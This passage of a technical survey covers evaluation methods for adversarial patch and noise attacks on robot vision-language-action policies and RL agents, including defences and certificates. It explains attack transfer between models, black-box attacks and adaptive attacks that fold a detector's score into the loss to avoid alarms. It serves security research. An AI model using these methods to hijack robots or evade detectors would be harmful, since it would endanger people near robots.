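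For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the usual measure of an attack is lost reward, as in the Atari tests by Huang and colleagues. Expressing that loss as a percentage of the original score can be misleading. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so a drop from 21 to 0 counts as a 100% loss, even though the agent still wins as many points as it loses and the drop is only half the largest possible.

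Studies of robot arms mostly report the task failure rate, which includes tasks the robot would have failed anyway. OpenVLA's Long model, for example, failed 46.3% of its tasks without any attack.

*AdvNav* avoids this problem by counting only the instructions that a navigation agent carries out correctly without an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent then fails. This works well for an agent that behaves identically on every run. But if a policy has some randomness and completes each task 90% of the time, it would fail about 10% of the selected tasks on a second run even without an attack. The tester should therefore run the selected tasks again without the attack and report that failure rate too.

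### Normalised action discrepancy

Wang, Han and colleagues, the designers of UADA, calculate the normalised action discrepancy (NAD) as follows:

NAD = (1/n) Σ |a′ᵢ − aᵢ| / dᵢ

Here aᵢ is the correct value, a′ᵢ is the policy's output, n is the number of action values counted, and dᵢ is the distance from aᵢ to the farther end of its range. If the correct forward movement is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the largest possible error is 1.2. An output of −0.4 is wrong by 0.6, so the NAD is 0.6/1.2, or 50%. If the correct movement were 0.9, the same error would give an NAD of 0.6/1.9, or 32%.

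NAD can distinguish attacks that have nearly the same failure rate. Patches made on simulated images to attack all three position values caused 99.5% of tasks to fail with the plain classification loss and 100% with UADA. Their NADs were 11.4% and 17.9%, so UADA pushed the arm further off course.

A higher NAD does not always mean more failures. Among the patches made with real images from BridgeData, UPA had a higher NAD than the classification loss (26.9% against 23.8%) but caused fewer failures (70.7% against 78.8%). One reason may be that NAD ignores the direction of an error. A push to the left followed by an equal push to the right counts the same as two pushes to the left, even though the first pair roughly cancels out. NAD also includes the policy's ordinary errors, so testers should also report it for clean images.

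### When a broken robot looks like a steered one

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats the task failure rate as the attack success rate, which is reasonable for an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, even counting how often the robot did what the attacker chose can mislead.

A patch meant to push a robot arm to the left may only disrupt the policy, with the arm ending up on the left by chance. To check for this, the tester can make a second patch that targets the right. If the arm ends up on the left in 70% of rollouts with the first patch and 60% with the second, the choice of target accounts for only 10 percentage points. Goals such as "stop" need this check most, because a disrupted policy may stop by itself.

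Safety breaches are a more relevant measure, but they depend heavily on the scene. A simulation with no person in it will record no breach of a minimum distance from people, however wildly the arm swings. A robot that moves too fast in 20% of clean rollouts needs the same baseline correction as one that fails 20% of its tasks without an attack. Few studies count breaches. Wang, Han and colleagues saw erratic movements on their real arm and described them as a serious risk to people, but reported only failed tasks.

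### Four controls

A patch of random noise with the same size and position as the adversarial patch shows how much harm comes from covering part of the image. In simulations by Wang, Han and colleagues, the noise patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 15.3% to 28.8% on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks but only from 20.8% to 21.0% on LIBERO-Goal. Testers therefore need to run this control for each group of tasks.

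Noise is a weak control for a patch that resembles an object. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also tested an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm. OpenVLA failed 66.2% of the Spatial tasks with this picture, compared with 26.8% with noise and 16.0% with no patch. The harmless picture in the DURA experiments also did more damage than noise usually does. A good set of controls includes at least one picture that the policy might process as a real object.

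The TRACO tests also used unseen layouts, which show whether a perturbation exploits the policy in general or works only on particular layouts. The success rate of TRACO's whole-image attack was about nine points lower on the unseen layouts.

The last control is to repeat the search with several random seeds. Testing one patch 500 times measures that patch precisely, but the same method might produce a much stronger or weaker one next time. *When Robots Obey the Patch* tested patches of four sizes on OpenVLA-OFT. Average task success fell steadily, from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 20.75% with one covering 10%. But on the Spatial tasks, the robot did better with the 10% patch (41%) than with the 7% patch (28%). A larger patch should not be weaker, so some of the difference probably comes from chance in the search.

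Each study also needs its own clean baseline. Three teams ran versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the same four groups of LIBERO tasks and found average failure rates of 23.5%, 25.6% and 32% without any attack. A reader comparing results across papers could mistake that gap of more than eight points for the effect of an attack.

### What 43 failures in 100 rollouts can establish

In the real-robot test of UADA, about 43 of 100 trials failed. If the trials are independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a failure rate p measured over n trials is

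p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.43 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.0495 and the 95% margin of error is 0.097, so the true failure rate could plausibly lie between 33% and 53%.

That interval is for the failure rate, not the attack's effect. If the same arm had failed 20 of 100 trials without the patch, the estimated effect would be 23 percentage points, with an interval from about 10 to 36. This interval is wider because both rates are uncertain.

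The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but the 100 trials covered only three kinds of task. For example, in simulation, UPA's BridgeData patch caused 57.2% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts to fail, over ten tasks with 50 rollouts each. Treating the 500 rollouts as independent gives a margin of 4 points, but the failure rate varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 24.4 points. An estimate of the failure rate on other tasks of this kind has a sample of only ten tasks, so its margin is about 17 points.

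The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, because it gives a margin of zero when every trial ends the same way. *When Robots Obey the Patch* reports nine real-robot trials with a patch, three on each of three tasks, and all nine failed. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 66% on the failure rate.

To rank two attacks that both reach 100%, the tester can reduce the budget or the patch size, or test the patches on a different model, because more rollouts do not help.

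### Three levels of knowledge

Huang and colleagues compared attackers who knew different amounts about the same Atari agents:

1. One had the target's weights.
2. One knew how the target had been built and trained but not its random starting weights, and computed perturbations on a separately trained policy.
3. One also lacked the training algorithm and its settings, and used a policy trained with a different algorithm.

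The team tried every pairing among its best policies. Attacks lowered the score less when the attacker knew less. But in most games, perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm still lowered it significantly, especially with larger budgets.

The ℓ1 attack was an exception. For most combinations of game and algorithm, it did nearly as much harm when computed from a different algorithm's policy as when computed from the target's own weights. This is probably because it changes a few pixels completely. A fake ball in Pong should mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whereas the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen may depend on quirks of one network.

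All these agents had the same network design, so the experiment measures how well attacks transfer between training runs and algorithms, but not between architectures. Today's VLA models differ in architecture, training data and the way they output actions.

### Patches that transfer between VLA models

Fu and colleagues argue that attacks such as UADA transfer badly because they work through the action outputs, which differ most from model to model. VLA-Hijack instead works through the vision encoder's image features. They noticed that patches optimised only to cause wrong actions often resemble robot joints. They infer that every VLA model must locate the robot's arm in the image before planning a movement.

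VLA-Hijack tries to hide the real arm and make the patch look like one. It minimises

Σ W · cos(z′, z) / Σ W + λ · L_inject

where z and z′ are the features of each image region without and with the patch. The weight W runs from 1 to 3 and is highest where the encoder pays most attention, which usually includes the arm. Lowering the first term makes the features in those regions unlike their normal values. L_inject falls as the patch's own features come to resemble a robot arm. For five steps, the attack compares them with words such as "robot" and "claw", and for the next five with the features of the real arm.

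Fu and colleagues made the patch using the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Spatial, then tested it on 11 other models, with 500 rollouts each. UniVLA and CronusVLA represent actions differently from OpenVLA. The table shows average task failure rates.

| Patch | Source model | Three other OpenVLA models | Four UniVLA models | Four CronusVLA models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 28.7% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
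| Random noise | 26.8% | 33.5% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of an arm | 66.2% | 44.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| UADA | 100% | 96.2% | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| VLA-Hijack | 100% | 99.9% | 73.6% | 21.1% |

On the source model, UADA and VLA-Hijack look equally strong. On UniVLA, VLA-Hijack raised the failure rate 68 percentage points above the clean rate, while UADA raised it only 13. On CronusVLA, even VLA-Hijack added only 13 points. The paper's main transfer figure, 61.64%, is an average over all 11 models, including three closely related to the source model. Without those three, the average is 47%.

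The table may understate how effective UADA is. When Fu and colleagues made UADA patches from BridgeData images, the four OpenVLA models failed 28% to 49% of their tasks, hardly more than with random noise. Wang, Han and colleagues had reported a 100% failure rate on all four models with the same kind of patch. The two teams may have used different numbers of steps or placed the patches differently. How much a new attack appears to outperform an old one depends partly on how well its designers reproduced the old one.

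UPA-RFAS, the attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also changes features instead of actions. Its designers found that a single linear map could account for about 65% of the variation between the source's features and a target's. They then proved that if A is such a map, and its error changes by at most e when the patch appears, the target's features must move by at least

σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − e

Here ‖Δz‖ is how far the source's features move, and σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction. This gives the attacker a reason to move the source's features as far as possible. But the guarantee means little if σ_min(A) is close to zero, which can happen even when the map fits well on average.

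The search alternates between adding an invisible perturbation of up to 2/255 to each training image, to make the patch less effective, and improving the patch against these harder images. This imitates an attack on a robust model without having to train one. Two further terms in the objective draw the model's attention to the patch and move the patch's features away from the meaning of the instruction.

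The designers made the patch below using the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long. OpenVLA-OFT uses an improved fine-tuning method, and π0 has a different backbone and training data. The table shows average task success across the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Target | No patch | UADA | UPA-RFAS | Share of successes lost to UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, including the source | 76.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 99% |
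| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 94% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a model for each group | 97.0% | 61.25% | 43.5% | 55% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 86.0% | 7% |

Shared training data seems to help the attacker. Among the separate OpenVLA-OFT models, the one fine-tuned on the source model's tasks, LIBERO-Long, completed only 3% of them, while the other three completed 43% to 66%. The 6-point drop on π0 was measured over 400 rollouts per condition, so the true drop could be about 2 to 10 points. UPA-RFAS's 2.5-point lead over the best older attack on π0 is within the margin of error. OpenVLA and π0 both have SigLIP vision encoders, so sharing a type of encoder does not ensure that a patch will transfer.

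A weak result on another model can also mean that the attack suits that model poorly. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, retested several patch attacks, using only LIBERO-Spatial tasks to make the patches, and also optimised patches specifically for π0. Even so, π0 completed 53% of the Spatial tasks under UPA-RFAS, against 12% under VLA-Hijack and 95% with no patch. Averaged over all four task groups, its success rate was 76% under UPA-RFAS and 21% under VLA-Hijack. π0 is therefore vulnerable to patches, despite its high success rate in the table above.

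### Attacks that use no gradients

The attackers in the transfer studies have no access to the target model, but they have exact gradients for another model. Yan and colleagues tested attackers with less information than this, as well as white-box attackers, on a fine-tuned OpenVLA model in LIBERO. They call their collection of attacks VLA-Fool.

| Attack | Access | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
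| Optimised patch on the robot's arm | White-box | 100% |
| Optimised patch that resembles an object | White-box | 75.4% |
| Instruction reworded using gradients | White-box | 79.2% |
| Random code added to the instruction | Black-box | 82.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Black-box | 84.9% |
| Speckle noise | Black-box | 53.8% |
| Gaussian noise | Black-box | 48.5% |

Two of the black-box attacks beat two of the white-box ones, but this does not mean access to the weights is useless, because the attacks change the input in different ways. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while a patch changes one region of the image. Random code adds new text, while the gradient attack replaces words in the existing instruction. To measure how much access to the weights helps, a tester would have to give both attackers the same freedom to change the input.

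The table also doesn't show how often OpenVLA fails without an attack. If its clean failure rate matched those other teams found, Gaussian noise would account for only about 16 to 25 points of the 48.5% failure rate under noise. Yan and colleagues also stopped each run after 200 control steps, which may be too few for some of the longest tasks even without an attack. Many of the rates they report for single groups of tasks are multiples of 1/42, 1/30 or 1/24, which suggests only a few dozen rollouts each. With 30 rollouts, the margin of error can reach 18 points.

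AdvNav does use feedback from its target. It attacks agents that follow written directions through scanned indoor scenes by adding a smooth pattern, like haze or dust on the lens, to every camera image. For each instruction, it tries ten patterns per round for up to 20 rounds. It keeps a pattern if the agent ends up further from its goal or takes a less efficient route. If the agent stays on course, AdvNav checks whether a wrong action has become more probable. The next round uses variations of the most successful patterns.

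| Attack | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| Black patch | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| AdvNav | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |

These attack success rates cover only instructions the agent carried out correctly on clean images. HAMT is a transformer trained for navigation, and MapGPT uses a general multimodal model to choose each move. The other three attacks also searched for their best settings, with the same number of tries. The black patch was the second most effective attack on HAMT and the least effective on MapGPT, so testing only one kind of corruption can misrepresent an agent's robustness.

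The MapGPT figures probably include some accidental failures. Of the 165 instructions tested, the agent must have solved exactly 107 in clean runs to give a rate of 48.6%, but 47, 94 or 141 to give AdvNav's 65.96%. The agent therefore seems to solve different instructions on different clean runs. Each attack had up to 200 tries per instruction, and an agent that fails 1% of its runs by accident has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 tries. Rerunning each final pattern several times would separate real effects from accidents. The other attacks had the same number of tries and did worse, so accidents cannot explain all of AdvNav's success.

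AdvNav's attacker also has more information than "black-box" suggests. It sees the probability of every possible action and the score at the end of each run, and it can restart the same journey dozens of times. In a test on HAMT, the attack succeeded 47.9% of the time with all this feedback and 30.9% without the action probabilities, while random search succeeded 23.4% of the time. An intruder who could only watch a real robot would have less information than any of these versions except random search. AdvNav includes no white-box attack on the same agents, so its results don't measure how much an attacker loses without the weights.

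The simplest attack in these studies needs neither gradients nor queries. Wang, Li and Xu inserted a second, ordinary robot arm into the camera images. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to 45%. On π0, the extra arm did more harm than the optimised patches of UPA-RFAS and EDPA, an attack on the vision encoder. The extra arm may cover more of the image than those patches, so the comparison may not be equal. But the result supports the theory that these policies can fail to distinguish the robot's own arm from another, which an attacker could exploit without any machine learning.

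### Do white-box tests overstate the threat?

Several of these papers consider full access unrealistic. *AdvNav* points out that companies often keep the models in deployed systems private. Yan and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and realistic threat to deployed VLA systems. *When Robots Obey the Patch* adds that a white-box result reveals little about how an attack would do on other policies. The transfer results give this view some support. VLA-Hijack's 100% failure rate could mislead a developer whose robot runs on something like CronusVLA, where the patch made on OpenVLA raises the failure rate from 8% to 21%.

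Wang, Li and Xu describe a more favourable situation for the attacker. Many developers fine-tune a public checkpoint on private data. The attacker can download the same checkpoint, make a patch with public data and use it on the fine-tuned robot without seeing the final weights or knowing the task. The researchers tested one such patch on a real WidowX arm running OpenVLA. The arm's task was to put a toy duck in a bowl, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and 5 of 20 with it. Unlike the 43% result, this one has a measured clean rate. The difference is far too large to be chance, although the test covers only one task.

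Much of the disagreement arises because people have different robots in mind. When the target is closely related to a public model, the white-box failure rate can be a fair estimate of what an attacker without the weights could achieve. In Fu and colleagues' test, the three OpenVLA relatives failed almost as often as the source model, although a new fine-tuning method can preserve a good share of a policy's successes, as with OpenVLA-OFT. When the policy has a different design, the white-box rate is a poor estimate, and the developer needs to test attacks transferred from several public models.

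The best possible white-box attack shows the worst case, since an attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can. Defenders of white-box testing also value it for this reason, but a particular attack may be much weaker than the best possible one. Fu and colleagues made a patch using the weights of the UniVLA model for LIBERO-Goal, and that model then failed 63.8% of its tasks. It failed 78.0% with a patch made on a different UniVLA model, without the Goal model's weights. The white-box result was therefore only a lower limit on the model's vulnerability.

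Low transfer rates are also lower limits on what attackers without the weights can achieve, and better attacks have already raised them. UADA, from 2024, added 13 points to UniVLA's failure rate when the patch came from OpenVLA. Less than two years later, VLA-Hijack added 68 points. The models had not changed, so the earlier figure reflected the limits of the attack more than the robustness of the policy.

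## Testing a policy that has been defended

A developer whose policy fails these tests can retrain it, clean its camera images, or check its actions before the robot executes them. Each of these changes makes the next test harder to interpret, because a lower failure rate may mean that the policy is more robust or only that the attack no longer finds perturbations that still exist.

### Putting the attack inside the training loop

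Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst inputs an attacker could produce within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is an attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes to each update, so training takes about 11 times as much computation. The attack also has to be strong, since the classifiers that learned to defeat FGSM without becoming robust were trained against a one-step attack.

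*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies PGD to demonstrated actions rather than images. It finds the small change in an action that most increases π0's flow-matching loss, then trains the policy on both the original and the changed action. It also penalises the policy if its action changes when the image is altered or the instruction is reworded. Over 17 kinds of disturbance, success rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA. The image disturbances included noise, blur and rotation. Guo, Wu and colleagues computed none of them from the finished policy's gradient, so the gains don't show how the policy would perform under a white-box attack.

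Adversarial training works less well in reinforcement learning. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, adding attacked observations to the training data often makes training unstable or gives little protection against strong attacks. In an earlier study, adversarial training raised a DQN agent's Pong score under attack from −21 to only −5, where a perfect score is +21. One likely reason is that the agent gathers its own data, so a strong attack during training keeps it from reaching the states where it could learn to play well.

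Some loss of clean performance may also be unavoidable. In a three-state example from the same paper, the policy that is best without an attack earns no reward under attack, because the attacker can make it confuse the states. A policy that chooses actions at random ignores its observations, so it still earns some reward. The paper also proves that under the strongest attacker, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

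### Penalising unstable actions

The 2020 paper's own defence adds a penalty to the training loss. For each state s that the agent visits, the penalty is the largest change in its action distribution that any allowed observation ŝ could cause:

max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, it equals Δ²/(2σ²). If a perturbation shifts the average steering command by 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the divergence is 0.02.

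The penalty uses KL divergence because it limits how much the probability of any set of actions can change. The change is at most √(KL/2), which is 10% here. The paper's limit on lost reward is informative only when this change is below about 1%. To stay below that with the same σ, the steering command could shift by only 0.01. The penalty can therefore make a policy much harder to attack without giving a useful guarantee.

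The maximal action difference attack tries to maximize nearly the same quantity that this penalty reduces. A tester who uses only that attack is checking the policy against something close to what it was trained to resist, and should add an attacker that learns to lower the policy's total reward.

Three other defences estimate the worst case differently:

- **RADIAL** (2020) calculates limits on the network's outputs instead of running an attack. If each light reading of the toy vehicle can shift by 0.01, h lies between 0.18 and 0.22 and the steering command between 0.72 and 0.88. The loss therefore can't exceed 0.078. Training lowers this upper limit along with the ordinary loss.
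- **WocaR** (2022) uses similar limits to work out which actions an attacker could cause in each state. It then trains a second network to estimate the lowest total reward those actions could lead to, and improves the policy on that estimate as well as on its ordinary reward.
- **ATLA**, described earlier, trains the policy and a learned attacker in turns.

The limits that RADIAL uses can be too pessimistic. Suppose part of a network computes 3x − 2x, with x between 0.4 and 0.6. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately and gives a range of 0 to 1, although the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. Such errors build up over many layers, and training may reduce the policy's clean performance to protect against outputs that no perturbation can cause.

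ATLA trains a policy only against attackers that learn alongside it, so the tester should freeze the policy and train new attackers from scratch, using several random seeds.

### Retraining the vision encoder of a VLA

Retraining a whole VLA against attacks takes a lot of compute, so several defences change only its vision encoder. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack on the encoder and a defence against it. The attack, EDPA, needs the encoder's weights but not the rest of the model's. It optimises a patch to make the image features differ from their clean values and to change how closely those features match the words of the instruction.

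The defence alternates between improving an EDPA patch and adjusting the encoder. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, v a clean image and v′ the same image with the patch, the encoder's training minimises

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps clean features where the rest of the model can use them, and the second moves patched features back to the same place. The patch restarts from random colours every 1,000 iterations so that the encoder does not adapt to just one pattern.

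In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that matching features is not enough, because a patch can also draw the model's attention away from the objects that matter. Their attack, AGSD, optimises a patch to do this. Their defence, SARF, trains the encoder so that the parts of the model that produce actions attend to the same image regions with and without a patch. It also preserves the features themselves and the similarities between features in regions relevant to the instruction.

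The table shows how often OpenVLA failed, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, as reported by Zhang, Yin and colleagues:

| Patch | No defence | EDPA's defence | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 26.0% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| AGSD | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

EDPA's defence removes nearly all the harm from random patches but much less of the harm from optimised ones. It barely helps against AGSD, which did not exist when Xu and colleagues designed the defence. Its protection also varies between tasks. Under the EDPA attack, the defended policy failed 39.4% of the Spatial tasks but 91.2% of the Long ones.

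Except under AGSD, the averages for EDPA's defence are those Xu and colleagues published, so the two defences were probably not tested against the same patches. The average effect of EDPA's defence on the clean failure rate is also uncertain. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the rate rose by only 1.5 points on average, but it rose by 5.3 points on the Object tasks and fell by 4.1 on the Goal tasks.

On a real PiPER arm with a printed AGSD patch, average success over three tasks was 23% with no defence, 41% with EDPA's defence and 65% with SARF. Without a patch, the undefended policy succeeded 72% of the time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues give no results for the defended policies without a patch, so it is unknown how much either defence reduces success on the real arm when there is no attack.

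### Training on ordinary disturbances

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) retrains a VLA in two stages. In the first, the policy trains on corrupted instructions and then on corrupted images, with the corruption gradually becoming more severe. In the second, it trains on clean data to recover its precision. Success on clean inputs changed little, falling by 1 point for OpenVLA and 0.75 for OpenVLA-OFT, and rising by 2.75 for π0.

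| OpenVLA's success rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text disturbances used in training | 47.1% | 68.1% |
| New text disturbances | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Image disturbances used in training | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| New image disturbances | 68.6% | 68.6% |

The STRONG-VLA abstract reports that the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate by up to 12.6 percentage points under disturbances used in training. That figure is the average of a 21-point gain for text disturbances and a gain of about 4 points for image disturbances. Success under new image disturbances did not change. In a separate comparison with stronger Gaussian noise, OpenVLA succeeded 0.8% of the time without a defence, 1.0% with STRONG-VLA and 60.9% with RobustVLA, which had been trained on stronger noise.

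The 16 image disturbances in STRONG-VLA include noise, blocked regions and rotations. None is computed from the policy's gradient, and even the "local noise patch" is random. The results are therefore useful for judging how the policy handles a dirty lens or a garbled instruction, but they provide little evidence about white-box attacks.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A defence can make attacks fail in a test without protecting the robot. If the toy vehicle rounds its light readings, FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow, but small shifts in the readings can still change its steering.

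In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three ways a defence can cause this kind of gradient masking. It can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding; add randomness, so that one gradient is a poor guide to the next; or use a chain of computation so long that the gradient vanishes or becomes enormous. They examined nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on one of these effects, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly.

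Several results suggest that the gradient, not the policy, is the reason an attack failed:

- **One step beats many.** A repeated attack with well-chosen settings should reach at least as high a loss as FGSM.
- **A black-box attack, such as random search, beats the white-box one.**
- **A huge budget still fails.** If the attacker may replace the whole image, the robot cannot see its surroundings and should fail almost every task that depends on the camera.

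For robots, testers should check the first two signs using the loss on individual frames, because FGSM can lower total reward more than PGD does even on an undefended policy.

A policy can show none of these signs and still not be robust. For example, enlarging the patch until it covered most of the image would help check SARF's low failure rates. If the failure rate stayed near 28%, the search would be broken. If it rose steadily, the low rate for small patches would be easier to believe.

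### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. At a minimum, the tester computes new perturbations on the defended policy's own weights. Many defences also need a different search:

- **Input cleaning.** If the defence blurs, compresses or otherwise cleans each image, the attack should include that step or a differentiable stand-in for it.
- **Randomness.** The attack should average its gradients, as with diffusion policies. *PDA* (2026), a defence for vision-language models, randomly rewords questions and breaks them into smaller ones. The paper notes that ordinary PGD, which uses one random version at a time, may be a poor match for such a defence.
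- **Detection.** The attack should add the detector's score to its loss, so that it looks for a perturbation that both causes failure and avoids an alarm.

Without these changes, the test measures how well old perturbations work on a new policy. A defence that has survived only FGSM or PGD with default settings is effectively untested, because its designers may have tuned it until that attack failed. AutoAttack exposed the same problem in many image defences.

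Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, show how large the difference can be on a robot policy. They retested EDPA's defence on OpenVLA-OFT, with patches in both camera views. They also tested their own method, SN-TRV, which copies robustness between policies without new adversarial training. It takes the changes that EDPA's defence made to the encoders of policies for other tasks, averages them, restores the size lost in averaging, and adds the result to the new policy's encoder.

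The table shows task success over 500 rollouts per condition. "Old patches" were made for the undefended policy, and "new patches" for the policy under test.

| Tasks and policy | No patch | Old patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, undefended | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, EDPA's defence | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, SN-TRV | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, undefended | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
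| Long, EDPA's defence | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, SN-TRV | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

On the Long tasks, a tester with only the old patches would have concluded that EDPA's defence removed most of the threat. New patches cut success by another 41 points. The old patches also made EDPA's defence look about six points better than SN-TRV on these tasks, but with new patches that lead disappeared. (SN-TRV's apparent lead of 2.8 points is within the margin of error.)

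The defended policy may be more vulnerable than even the new patches show. Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept EDPA's original loss, which targets the features that the defence protects, and optimised the two cameras' patches separately. Optimising both patches together to attack the policy's final actions might do more harm.

The use of old or new patches may also explain why two papers report different results for EDPA's defence. Under the EDPA attack, OpenVLA with this defence completed 60% of the Goal tasks in tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who used old patches, but only 26% in tests by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues do not say which version of the encoder their patches were made for, but new patches would account for their lower figure.

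SARF has also been tested against new patches, but only ones made with AGSD. AGSD's loss relies mainly on attention, which SARF trains the model to keep stable. A harder test would be to optimise a new UADA patch on the SARF model, because UADA targets the robot's movements and can exploit any weakness that leads to a wrong one.

### Checking the camera against the joints

Robots can use a defence that image classifiers can't, because their joint sensors measure the arm's position without the camera. Wang, Li and Xu use these readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compare this with where the encoder's features most resemble a robot. A large mismatch triggers an alarm. The defence then finds the image regions that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the encoder, one group at a time, until the mismatch is small enough or a set limit is reached.

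With this defence, OpenVLA's average success under UADA rose from 0% to 64%, and its clean success stayed at 68%. On π0, success under VLA-Hijack rose from 21% to 89%, while clean success was almost unchanged at 92%. In the test on the real WidowX arm described earlier, the defence raised the number of successful trials with the patch from 5 to 16 out of 20.

Wang, Li and Xu also designed two attacks against their defence, both based on UADA and tested on OpenVLA with the Spatial tasks. One penalises the patch for changing the features of the real arm. The other adds the detector's mismatch score to the loss and assumes the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. In both cases, a weak penalty left the attack effective, but the patch optimised with a weak penalty on the mismatch score still set off the alarm. A strong penalty reduced the attack to roughly the effect of random noise.

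These are better tests than most defences have faced, but neither attack targeted the step that hides parts of the image, so we don't know whether a patch could make the defence hide the object the robot needs. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that an attack could change how the policy sees an object without affecting how it sees the arm, in which case their detector would have no mismatch to find. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't alter the joint readings.

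### What a certificate guarantees

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within a stated budget, so it can rule out a better attack within that budget. The property it proves may still be much narrower than "the robot will complete its task".

| Evidence | What it establishes | Budget | Covers a whole rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|
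| An attack that fails | This search found no harmful perturbation | The one tested | Only for that attack |
| CROP, action certificate | The agent keeps its preferred action | ℓ2 distance at one state | No |
| CROP, reward certificate | Total reward stays above a limit | Stated ℓ2 limit | Yes, up to a set number of steps |
| CertVLA | Actions stay close to ones computed without the patch | Any patch up to a set size | Yes, if every decision passes |

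CROP (2021) certifies agents that choose among discrete actions. It adds random noise to each observation many times and averages the resulting Q-values. Averaging smooths the Q-values, which limits how fast they can change with the input. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

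can change the preferred action. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.5, r is 0.064. Spread evenly over the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent, that is about a tenth of one brightness step per pixel. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of the game from the agent, which can lower its clean score.

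CROP's reward certificates cover the case where an attacker exceeds the certified radius at one of the states, which action certificates for each state do not. One version smooths the whole run at once. Another searches every sequence of actions an attacker could cause, and the number of sequences can grow very quickly with the length of the run. All these certificates apply to the agent with averaged or noisy observations, not to the original policy, and they hold with high probability because CROP estimates the averages from samples.

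Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, certify continuous robot actions against patches. At each new image, the method works as follows:

1. It covers one region of the image with a mask and computes the policy's action.
2. It keeps that mask, adds a second one at every position in turn, and computes the action each time.
3. If all these actions are close enough to the first, the robot executes the first action and the decision is certified.
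4. Otherwise, it starts again with the first mask somewhere else. If no position passes, the robot executes the best candidate without a certificate.

At least one of the second masks must cover the patch completely, so the action computed with that mask can't depend on the patch. The defender doesn't know which mask does this, but an action that matches the actions computed with every second mask must match that one too. A mask 75 pixels wide that moves in steps of 38 pixels completely covers any patch up to 38 pixels wide, so the certificate would not apply to the 50-by-50-pixel patches that Xu and colleagues used.

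Lu and colleagues use clean rollouts to set the required closeness, so that at least half of new clean rollouts should pass at every decision. A looser limit would let more rollouts pass, but would also let the patch change the actions more.

| Policy | Success under patch attacks | Success with every decision certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
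| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

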